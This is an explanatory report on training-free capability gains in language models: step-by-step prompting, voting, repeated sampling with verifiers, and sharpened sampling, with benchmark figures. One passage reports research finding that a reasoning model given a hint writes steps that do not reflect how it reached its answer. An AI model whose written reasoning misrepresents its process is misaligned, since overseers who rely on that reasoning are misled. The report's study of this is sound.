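# Capability gains from prompting, scaffolding and elicitation without a training run

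## What counts as a gain without training

A large language model is a program that continues text. The companies that build these models can make them more capable by training them, which is slow and expensive, or by changing how they use a finished model. They might ask it to reason step by step, generate many answers and keep the best one, connect it to a search engine, or run it inside software that lets it take actions and respond to the results. These methods don't change the model itself, but they can raise its test scores a great deal. How large have these gains been compared with the gains from training? Can they continue on one fixed model, or do they run out until someone trains a new one?

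### Weights, tokens and the price of a training run

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This picking, called sampling, involves chance, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next.

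A training run is the computation that sets or changes a model's weights. It begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts enormous amounts of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever a prediction is off. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and changes the weights to make them more likely. After training comes inference, in which the model answers questions and its weights stay fixed. The computation used for this, called inference compute, grows roughly with the size of the model times the number of tokens it processes.

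According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A rough calculation gives the same order of magnitude. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model to take more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts operations to dollars by dividing them by the number one chip performs in an hour in practice and multiplying by the chip's hourly price. With its assumptions for pre-training (chips at 15 to 35% of peak speed, $1.50 to $3.00 an hour), 10^26 operations cost between $120 million and $560 million. This covers only the final run, which produces the released model. Denain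 and Wu attribute about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 to the final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research.

Testing a new prompt takes very little compute compared with training a model. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 test tasks, since early changes to a system tend to have effects large enough to show up in a small sample. Suppose a researcher tries new instructions on 50 tasks with the largest Llama 3.1 model, and each task takes 10,000 tokens. At the usual estimate of two operations per weight per token, the experiment needs about 4 × 10^17 operations, or a little over an hour on a single high-end chip running at a tenth of its peak speed. Training that model took 30.84 million chip-hours, according to *From Question Answering to Task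 Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026). A thousand such experiments would use less than 0.01% of that.

Guo and colleagues also note that the extra training added little on some tests, with gains of 2.6 points on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. These figures may understate the benefit of training, because scores near the top of a test have little room to rise, whatever causes the improvement, and the larger model may well have gained more on harder work. Some experiments without training also use more compute than the one above. An agent can work through millions of tokens on a single task, and some methods that search for better software around a model run that model thousands of times.

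### Prompts, harnesses and verifiers

The prompt is the text a model receives before it answers. It contains the instructions, the question, and any accompanying examples or documents. Rewording it is the simplest way to change the model's behaviour without changing its weights.

A harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around a fixed model. It consists of the model's standing instructions, its tools, its memory and the loop that controls it. For example, a harness for repairing software sends the model a bug report and a list of commands it may use. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the output to the prompt, and the model writes the next command. This repeats until the model reports that the job is finished or the harness reaches its step limit. An evaluation harness is separate software that hands out test tasks and records the scores.

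Guo and colleagues define an agent as a model plus a harness, and divide the harness into six parts: what the model observes, what information enters its prompt, the control loop, the actions it can take, the stored state of the work, and the checks on what it does. This division makes it easier to see how an unchanged model can do better. For example, if the harness shows only the end of a long error log and the cause is at the top, the model will probably guess wrong. A harness that shows the right lines fixes the failure without giving the model any new ability. As Anthropic points out, a test of an agent measures the model and the harness together, so a model's leaderboard score may depend a good deal on the harness used.

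Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show ability it already has. According to Guo and colleagues, a better prompt improves how a task is presented to the model and how the model uses its existing capabilities, but does not reliably provide knowledge the model lacks. An overhang is ability that a model has but nobody has yet elicited. The term "elicitation" fits less well when a model uses a search engine, which gives it facts that were never in its weights, and people disagree about how much of the resulting success to credit to the model.

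A verifier, the last of these terms, is a test, program or model that judges whether a candidate answer is correct. Anthropic sorts the graders that score agents into three kinds, and the same kinds of check can be used inside a harness to choose among answers or make the model try again. Checks written in code are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a good answer in an unexpected form. A second model can judge open-ended work, but its verdicts vary from run to run and need calibrating against human judgments. Human experts' judgments are the reference standard, but they are slow and expensive to obtain.

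### Where the boundary lies

In this report, a gain is training-free if the model's weights don't change. This includes gains from changing the prompt, sampling, tools or control loop, but excludes gains from even a small fine-tuning or reinforcement learning run.

Much of the literature uses a broader category that includes some training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed what they call post-training enhancements, meaning any technique that improves a model after its initial training. The term covers both asking a model to think step by step and fine-tuning it on a cleaned set of scientific texts. Their estimates of each technique's one-time upfront cost let a reader separate the techniques that require training from those that don't.

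| Technique | What developers do | One-time training cost, as a share of the original training compute | Training-free? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Put a few solved examples in the prompt | 0 | Yes |
| Step-by-step prompting | Ask for intermediate reasoning before the answer | 0 | Yes |
| Agents | Let copies of the model share out sub-tasks and use a memory | 0 | Yes |
| WebGPT | Fine-tune a model to use a web browser | about 0.01% | No |
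| Trained verifier | Train a verifier to rate 100 candidate solutions | about 0.05% | No |
| Toolformer | Fine-tune a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | about 0.1% | No |
| InstructGPT | Fine-tune a model to follow instructions, using human preferences | about 0.31% | No |
| Data cleaning | Fine-tune a model on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 10% | No |

Davidson and colleagues reasonably grouped all of these together, because they wanted to know who could afford to improve a frontier model, and in 2023 nearly everything after pre-training was cheap enough for a wide range of people. That is no longer true of everything on the list. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and explains this partly by OpenAI's decision to focus on scaling up post-training, where an extra dollar bought more improvement. Post-training at that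 scale is itself a major training expense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent progress increasingly to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use. That statement combines gains that require training with gains that don't, so it can't be cited as evidence for training-free gains alone.

Some cases are hard to classify. A developer can describe a calculator in the prompt without changing the weights, but a current model probably handles the description well because its earlier post-training included thousands of tool calls. If a developer trains a verifier to choose among a fixed model's answers, the answering model is unchanged, but the system as a whole needed a training run. The gain is training-free only if the verifier already existed, such as a set of software tests or an off-the-shelf model. Reasoning models are the hardest to classify. Developers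 use reinforcement learning to train them to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before the final answer. Letting such a model write for longer uses only inference compute, but the extra writing is useful because of that training. "Training-free" therefore describes the last step of an improvement, regardless of how much earlier training that step relied on. Elicitation is the wider term, since researchers also use light fine-tuning to bring out what a model can already do.

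### Counting successes

Because sampling involves chance, a test of a language model needs a rule about how many attempts to allow. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt, averaged over attempts. Pass@k, also called coverage, is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves one particular task with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times running with probability (1 − p)^k, so that

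pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a probability p = 0.1 of solving a task on each independent try, its probability of solving it at least once in k = 20 tries is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 0.88. A model that usually fails the task on a single try will therefore usually solve it at least once in twenty.

The formula holds for one task at a time and can be badly wrong when applied to an average success rate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's Codex on 164 hand-written programming problems, with unit tests (short programs that run the code and check its output) as the verifier. They print three of the problems, which Codex solves with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. With twenty attempts, the probabilities of at least one success rise to almost 1, 0.98 and 0.10, and their average rises from 0.36 to 0.69. Applying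 the formula to the average of 0.36 would give more than 0.999, because it treats the hardest problem as if it were of average difficulty. On the full set, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred, a very large gain on fixed weights, but if every problem had been equally hard, a hundred samples would have solved practically all of them.

There is a further catch, which is that nobody knows p. The tempting shortcut is to estimate it from a batch of samples and put the estimate into the formula, and Chen and colleagues show that this gives a biased result. The bias runs downwards. Suppose 20 samples contain exactly one correct answer. Then p looks like 0.05 and the formula gives a pass@20 of 0.64, although this batch of 20 did contain a solution. Their remedy is to draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

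1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. They used n = 200 for values of k up to 100, and averaged the result over the problems.

A gain in pass@k is usable only if something can identify the right answer among the samples. Chen and colleagues tested a version of Codex with further fine-tuning, which solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample. With 100 samples per problem and unit tests to select the answer, it solved 77.5%. Without the tests, submitting the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%. So about 7 of the 40 percentage points of improvement remained without the tests. Pass@k is also a poor guide to reliability. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed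 three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

### Why forecasters need the distinction

Forecasts of AI progress tend to start from the chips, data and better algorithms that go into training runs. Davidson and colleagues observed in 2023 that forecasters had paid little attention to improvements made to a model after training, and proposed measuring these gains by the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. The omission matters most if the growth of compute slows, and current rates are hard to sustain for long. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, with growth of about fourfold a year. Two more years at that pace would take annual spending from about $40 billion to $640 billion. If useful discoveries depend on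 ever larger training runs, progress should slow when growth in spending or chip supply slows. If they don't need large runs, AI research could continue with existing compute, and a forecast based only on training inputs would be too low. Denain and Wu find that final training runs take only a minority of research spending, but much of the rest pays for experiments that are themselves smaller training runs, so the spending figures don't settle which possibility is closer to the truth.

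The distinction also matters for safety testing. A test before release measures what the testers managed to elicit with the prompts and harnesses then available, and someone else may get more out of the same weights a year later. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer: developers would apply protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous. How wide the buffer should be depends on how much more ability can be elicited from the model without further training.

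## Prompting a model to reason step by step

A simple way to raise a model's score without training it is few-shot prompting, which means putting solved examples in the prompt. For example, a user can list three English words, each followed by its French translation, and end with a fourth English word. The model will probably continue the pattern and supply the missing translation. In zero-shot prompting, the user gives only the question or an instruction. OpenAI made few-shot prompting popular in 2020 with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. The method worked poorly on problems that take several steps, such as arithmetic word problems, and larger models often did little better. Results improved when the examples showed the working as well as the answer.

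### From a text adventure to a research paper

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and some early users reached it through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the model wrote the story. By July, people were sharing prompts for holding conversations with GPT-3 through the game (Marginal Revolution, 2020). Some players noticed that the model failed at most simple multiplication problems but could often solve them if the player wrote a scene in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time. *NN Inner Monologue*, a page by the writer Gwern, dates the discovery to July 2020 and lists several later rediscoveries.

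Academic researchers came to the idea mostly through training. In 2021 a Google team fine-tuned models to write out a Python program's intermediate results line by line on a "scratchpad" before predicting its output. The same year, two other researchers suggested the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", but did not measure how well it worked across tasks. The Google paper *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave the method its present name and its first broad test in January 2022, 20 months after GPT-3 and 18 months after the players' discovery.

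How much the delay mattered is debatable. Writing out the steps is an obvious thing to try on a maths problem, so academic researchers may have found the technique independently of the game, and most models of 2020 and 2021 were too small to benefit. But GPT-3 was large enough. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested the original GPT-3 series and found that the largest version improved sharply with step-by-step reasoning. This is a fairly clear case of an overhang, since the ability was in the 2020 weights and few people knew how to elicit it. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak) quotes Dario Amodei, a former head of research at OpenAI, as saying that a developer has to release a model to a million people to discover some of what the model can do.

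### The first measurements

Wei and colleagues illustrate the method with two short problems. In the prompt's example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. In the new question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. If the example gives only its answer, 11, the model wrongly answers 27. If the example also explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, the model imitates the explanation, working out that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

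For the full experiment, they wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight on four of their five sets of arithmetic problems. The comparison prompt had the same kind of examples with the answers alone. The results on GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems, depended heavily on the size of the model. (The GPT-3 sizes are the researchers' best guess, because OpenAI had not confirmed them.)

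| Model | Weights | GSM8K, examples with answers only | GSM8K, examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
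| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The examples with working lowered the score of every model in the table with fewer than about 10 billion weights. The small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often never reached an answer the scoring program could read. Wei and colleagues concluded that the method helps only at around 100 billion weights, but the threshold is less definite in their own figures, since PaLM gained 20 points at 62 billion. That gain was also larger than the 8 points Google added to PaLM's plain score by making the model almost nine times bigger.

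Prompting also compared well with fine-tuning. OpenAI had earlier fine-tuned GPT-3 on thousands of GSM8K training problems and reached 33%, or 55% when a trained verifier chose among sampled answers. With the eight examples in its prompt, a later version of GPT-3 reached 46.9% without any training on the task. OpenAI had further trained that version to follow instructions, so the comparison isn't perfect.

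In arithmetic, the exact examples mattered less than one might expect. When three people each wrote their own explanations, the largest LaMDA model scored between 14.3% and 17.6% on GSM8K, compared with 6.5% without explanations. Other tasks were more sensitive to the examples. When the model had to track whether a coin was still heads up after a series of flips, its score ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who had written them. Two of the researchers failed to write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third then wrote one that solved the task perfectly. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

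Kojima and colleagues showed that step-by-step prompting works without worked examples. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then fed the reasoning back with a request for the final answer. With a late version of GPT-3, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Prompts with eight examples reached 15.6% when the examples gave only answers and 48.7% when they also showed the working. On MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, the sentence raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%. Google's PaLM improved by similar amounts, so the effect was not specific to OpenAI's training data.

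"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" reports results for fifteen other openings on MultiArith. The single word "First," worked almost as well as "Let's think step by step", at 77.3%, while "Let's think" alone reached 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." barely changed the original score, and "Abrakadabra!" lowered it slightly. The useful phrases are all ones that a worked solution would naturally follow.

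Some of the measured gains depended on the comparison prompt. On the coin-flip task, step-by-step prompting appeared to raise accuracy from 12.8% to 91.4%. When the researchers used a plainer request for the answer, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 87.8%, so more than half of the apparent gain came from a poor baseline. On GSM8K, using the plainer request made almost no difference.

### Why writing the steps helps

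Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text through a fixed number of layers. One pass through them, called a forward pass, produces one token. Each layer handles all the tokens of the prompt in parallel, but layer 40 can use only what layers 1 to 39 have produced. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can each build on the last before the model has to answer.

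Writing tokens lets a model do more successive computation than its layers allow in a single pass, because the last layer's output becomes text that goes back into the first layer on the next pass. In a model with 100 layers, a one-token answer has at most 100 layers of successive computation behind it, while an answer that follows 200 tokens of reasoning can have about 20,000. The written tokens also serve as working memory, which a transformer otherwise lacks between passes.

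Wei and colleagues tested three simpler explanations on LaMDA. The first was that the model only needed more computation, so they had it write a row of dots before answering. The second was that the reasoning helped it retrieve relevant knowledge, in which case reasoning placed after the answer in the examples should also help. The third was that it only needed to write down the equation. None of these prompts beat the 6.5% baseline on GSM8K, and the dots scored 6.4%. The dots result fits the theory above. Each dot gives the model an extra pass, but because every dot is the same, it carries no intermediate result back to the first layer.

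The model also has to be able to do each step reliably. *NN Inner Monologue* calculates that if a model gets each of n steps right with probability p, it gets them all right with probability pⁿ. For five steps, that is 59% when p = 0.9 and 95% when p = 0.99. Splitting a problem into easier steps raises p, and small improvements in p compound over the whole problem. The same calculation helps explain why small models failed. They made errors so often at each step that extra steps mostly gave them more chances to go wrong.

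In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much the extra tokens can add in principle, by analyzing which problems a transformer can solve as the input gets longer if it may write a given number of tokens before answering.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within TC⁰, the class that circuits of a fixed depth can solve however long the input is |
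| About log n | At most slightly more, and nobody has identified a problem where it helps |
| Proportional to n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, such as following five cups through a long series of swaps |
| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the class P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only which of a fixed number of states it is in. Tracking five cups as they are shuffled is a task of this kind, with one state for each order of the cups. If the complexity class TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as most complexity theorists believe, no transformer can do this in a single pass for inputs of every length, but a transformer can do it if it writes down the new order after each swap.

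The central result is a pair of bounds. Let CoT(t) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t tokens, and TIME(t) the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t steps. Then

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

if one ignores logarithmic factors on the right. The left half says that t written tokens are worth at least t steps of ordinary computation. To prove it, Merrill and Sabharwal have the transformer simulate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine: its state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which it moved. On the next pass, the transformer adds up the past moves to find the current position on the tape, looks up the last symbol written there, and works out the following step. With no limit on the number of tokens, transformers can simulate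 any Turing machine, according to the survey of results in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

These theorems have limits. The left half assumes an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks back at earlier tokens, and a slight change to the standard design. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that any particular model has them. Running a large model for a polynomial number of passes would probably take too much compute. GSM8K problems take only a few steps, so a large model's failure to answer them directly may not be due to its number of layers. The pⁿ calculation probably comes closer to explaining it. The theory is more relevant to long problems, which it shows a fixed stack of layers cannot solve without written steps, however much it is trained.

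### Where it helps, and whether the steps are the real cause

If step-by-step prompting helps because the model carries out a computation in stages, it should help most on tasks that consist of such a computation. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) found this pattern across 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers presented at three conferences in 2024. Step-by-step prompts improved scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8% with step-by-step prompts and 56.1% without them.

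Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. They also separated planning a solution (turning a question into equations, for example) from executing it, and found that the written steps mainly helped with execution. Even the small gains on other tasks may overstate the method's benefit, because a step-by-step answer uses more inference compute than a direct one. They point out that a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount of compute, perhaps by combining answers to several prompts.

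Results from the earlier experiments were more mixed on commonsense tasks. Wei and colleagues found that PaLM's largest version improved from 80.5% to 95.4% at judging whether sentences about sport were plausible, but only from 78.1% to 79.9% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice quiz about everyday situations. Kojima and colleagues saw GPT-3's score on that quiz fall from 68.8% to 64.6% when they added their phrase. The model's reasoning sometimes led to several acceptable options, and it named them all.

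A better score does not prove that the model reached its answer by the steps it wrote, since it might settle on an answer early and then write plausible steps leading to it. One check is to estimate, after each written step, how likely the model is to succeed if it continues from there. A step that matters should change the estimate. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) applies this test to Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. On ordinary questions, the model's output typically contained at least one step that produced a lasting change of at least 0.1 in the estimate. When the prompt included a hint, such as an expert's opinion that the answer was B, most outputs contained no such step. In one example, the estimate stayed close to 1 throughout, so the reasoning contributed nothing.

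This is consistent with the evidence that the steps raise scores on hard problems. A model that can't get the answer in a single pass can use the steps to reach it, but if it already has the answer, from a hint or because the question is easy, it may write reasoning that has no effect on the result. Readers can't easily tell from a finished solution which of these happened. Training may not help. According to NYU's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pavel Izmailov, a professor there who also works with Anthropic's reasoning-model team, doubts that current methods reward models for writing steps that reflect how they reached the answer.

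### What the prompt adds to current models

In 2022 a user had to ask a model to reason step by step, because people rarely write out their working in ordinary text and a model trained to imitate that text would not do so either. Developers now include large numbers of worked solutions in post-training, and reasoning models write long chains of thought by default. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, as a result, the method now also works in smaller models.

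*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the old prompts still help three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Mathstral specializes in mathematics, Qwen2.5 is a general model with strong reasoning scores, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without special training for reasoning. The last column shows the best result with any number of worked examples from the GSM8K training set.

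| Model | GSM8K, question only | With "Let's think step by step" | With worked examples, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The phrase still raised Llama's score by 14 points but added only about 2 for the other two models, and the worked examples lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract the model, which has to copy their style and format while solving the problem. Examples that Mathstral had written itself did little harm, which supports this explanation. Formatting caused much of Qwen's trouble. Given one example, it scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the prescribed form, and 86.9% when a second prompt asked the model to state its answer. All three models are small and date from 2024, so these results are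 better evidence of the direction of change than of its current size.

Step-by-step reasoning itself may still be valuable. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies compare it with a supposedly direct answer, but many models write out their reasoning when asked for the answer alone. Even when told not to show any working under any circumstances, 29 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) gave long answers a third of the time. To get a truly direct answer, Ariel and colleagues wrote the beginning of the final answer for the model and let it add only 16 tokens.

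The difference was large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship and the most accurate of the 36 models on mathematics. It was tested on 398 competition problems with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised its score by 2.7 points over asking for the answer alone, but by 16.0 points over the forced answers. The first gain was small because the model wrote long replies to 79% of the problems even without the step-by-step prompt. The 16 points may somewhat overstate the value of the reasoning, since starting a model's reply and cutting it short can disturb its answer in other ways.

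The same effect complicates few-shot prompting. Five examples that gave answers without reasoning lowered average GSM8K scores by 5.7 points when the models could write freely, but raised them by 2.9 points when the models had to answer directly. The examples led the models to answer briefly, reducing the share of long replies from 44% to 4%. A prompt that helped GPT-3 in 2020 can therefore hurt a newer model's performance by stopping it from reasoning.

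Among the 29 open-weight models, stronger models gained more from reasoning when the baseline was forced answers. On the competition problems, each additional point of forced-answer accuracy was associated with about 1.07 more points of gain. When the baseline was ordinary requested answers, the figure was 0.03, so stronger models gained almost no more than weaker ones. Newer models may therefore benefit more from written reasoning even as the instruction to reason adds less.

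The leading developers' flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off, but users can choose how much the models reason. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, describes an effort setting on OpenAI's reasoning models. Lower settings give faster answers and use fewer tokens. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, so users pay for the reasoning as well as the answer.

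## Sampling many answers and choosing or revising them

Step-by-step prompting improves a single attempt at a question. A user can also have the model answer the same question several times. The extra answers help only if the user can turn them into one better answer, such as by taking a vote, running a test, or having the model criticise and rewrite its work.

### Voting among sampled answers

In their experiments with worked examples, Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, kept the same examples but sampled 40 answers to each question, each with its own chain of thought. They ignored the reasoning and took the most common final answer. Self-consistency, as the method is called, relies on different correct chains of thought agreeing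 on an answer more often than incorrect ones do.

On GSM8K, voting raised the score of the largest PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% and the score of a late version of GPT-3 from 60.1% to 78.0%. Weaker models gained less. UL2, which has 20 billion weights, improved from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four words, UL2 scored 0% without voting and still scored 0% with it, because there were almost no correct answers to count.

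Voting works when the right answer is more likely than any one wrong answer, even if the model is wrong more often than not. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.4 and each of three wrong answers with probability 0.2. With 5 votes and ties broken at random, the winning answer is right with probability 0.51. With 40 votes, the probability is about 0.89, and it approaches 1 as the number of votes increases.

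If the right answer still has probability 0.4, but one wrong answer has probability 0.45 and the remaining 0.15 goes to something else, voting makes the result worse. The answer with the most votes is right with probability about 0.37 after 40 votes and about 0.04 after 1,000. The model's single answers are equally accurate in both cases, but in the second its errors cluster on one mistake. As the number of votes grows, the score on a whole test levels off at the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is right.

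Voting also needs answers that software can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two correct proofs or programs rarely have the same wording, so a simple count would treat them as different answers.

### Repeated sampling with a verifier

With a reliable verifier, one correct answer among thousands of attempts is enough, even if a wrong answer is more common. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this by drawing 10,000 answers per problem on sets of maths and programming problems, and 250 per problem on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source software. On SWE-bench Lite, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 43% with a single attempt.

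That comparison makes repeated sampling look better than it is, because the same tests were used to choose and grade the solution. A programmer with a new bug often has no test to confirm that a fix works. The 56% is therefore coverage, or pass@250, and a user's success rate could be lower.

Brown and colleagues found that coverage c often follows a simple curve in the number of samples k:

c ≈ exp(a·k^b),

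where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the task. A curve through the two SWE-bench figures has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. It predicts 27% for five attempts, fairly close to the 29.6% they measured. If the same curve held further out, 2,500 attempts would solve about 70%, so ten times the compute would buy 14 more points. The curve flattens because the first few attempts solve the easy problems, and those that remain have a low chance of success per attempt.

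The gap between coverage and what a selector can pick out is clearest on MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 samples and to 98.4% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the correct answers by majority voting and with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the largest improvement from any of their selection methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The problems solved only with extra samples had few correct answers among them, so the right answer couldn't win a vote, and the reward model usually missed it.

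Some of the coverage in mathematics may come from lucky guesses, since the scoring checks only the final number. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the same Llama model's solutions to GSM8K problems that had reached the correct answer, and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, even on problems the model rarely solved. This suggests a better verifier could recover much of the gap for that model. They did not check the reasoning of Pythia-160M, a tiny model whose MATH coverage rose from 0.27% to 57% over 10,000 samples, and lucky guesses may account for more of its gain.

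Software tests are imperfect verifiers too. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of problems had tests that gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same solution. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the tests rejected a solution listed as correct for 35 of the 122 problems that Brown and colleagues checked. With thousands of attempts, even a rare flaw in a test has many chances to let a wrong answer through.

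Sampling also fails if the chance of success per attempt is close to zero. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion weights, solved none even with 10,000 attempts. A model with a 0.03% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would have a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code, in which case the models would need more training.

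### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

When no test is available, the model's own probabilities may help identify the right answer. Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the average probability the model gave to the answer's tokens, but PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K with this method and 74.4% with a plain vote. The model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong answers. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, gained more from the probabilities by using them while the model was generating its answer.

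Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model, which has had pre-training but no post-training, favour answers that were already probable. If so, a different way of sampling might achieve the same without training. Karan and Du, who worked mainly with base models, sampled from the power distribution, which replaces the model's probability p(x) for each complete answer x with a value proportional to p(x)^α. They found that α = 4 worked best. An answer that was twice as probable as another then becomes 2⁴, or 16, times as probable.

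The usual way to make a model stick to likely text is to lower its temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Low temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately, whereas the power distribution sharpens the probabilities of whole answers, and the results can differ. Suppose a model has only three possible answers. One begins with A and has probability 0.4, and two begin with B and have probability 0.3 each. At the low temperature that corresponds to α = 4, A has weight 0.4⁴ and B has weight 0.6⁴, so the model begins with A only 16% of the time. Under the power distribution, A has weight 0.4⁴ and B has weight 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴, so the model begins with A 61% of the time. The power distribution can therefore favour an opening that leads to one very probable answer over an opening that leads to several less probable ones.

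Computing the power distribution exactly would require the probability of every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after that position. The software then replaces the old version x with the new version x′ with probability

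min{1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]},

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current version is x. The q terms correct for the fact that the model proposes some versions more often than others. After ten such steps, the model writes the next block. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, this took almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

The comparison was with the same models after they had been trained on MATH's training problems using GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. HumanEval is the set of programming problems that Chen and colleagues used to test Codex.

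| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power distribution | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
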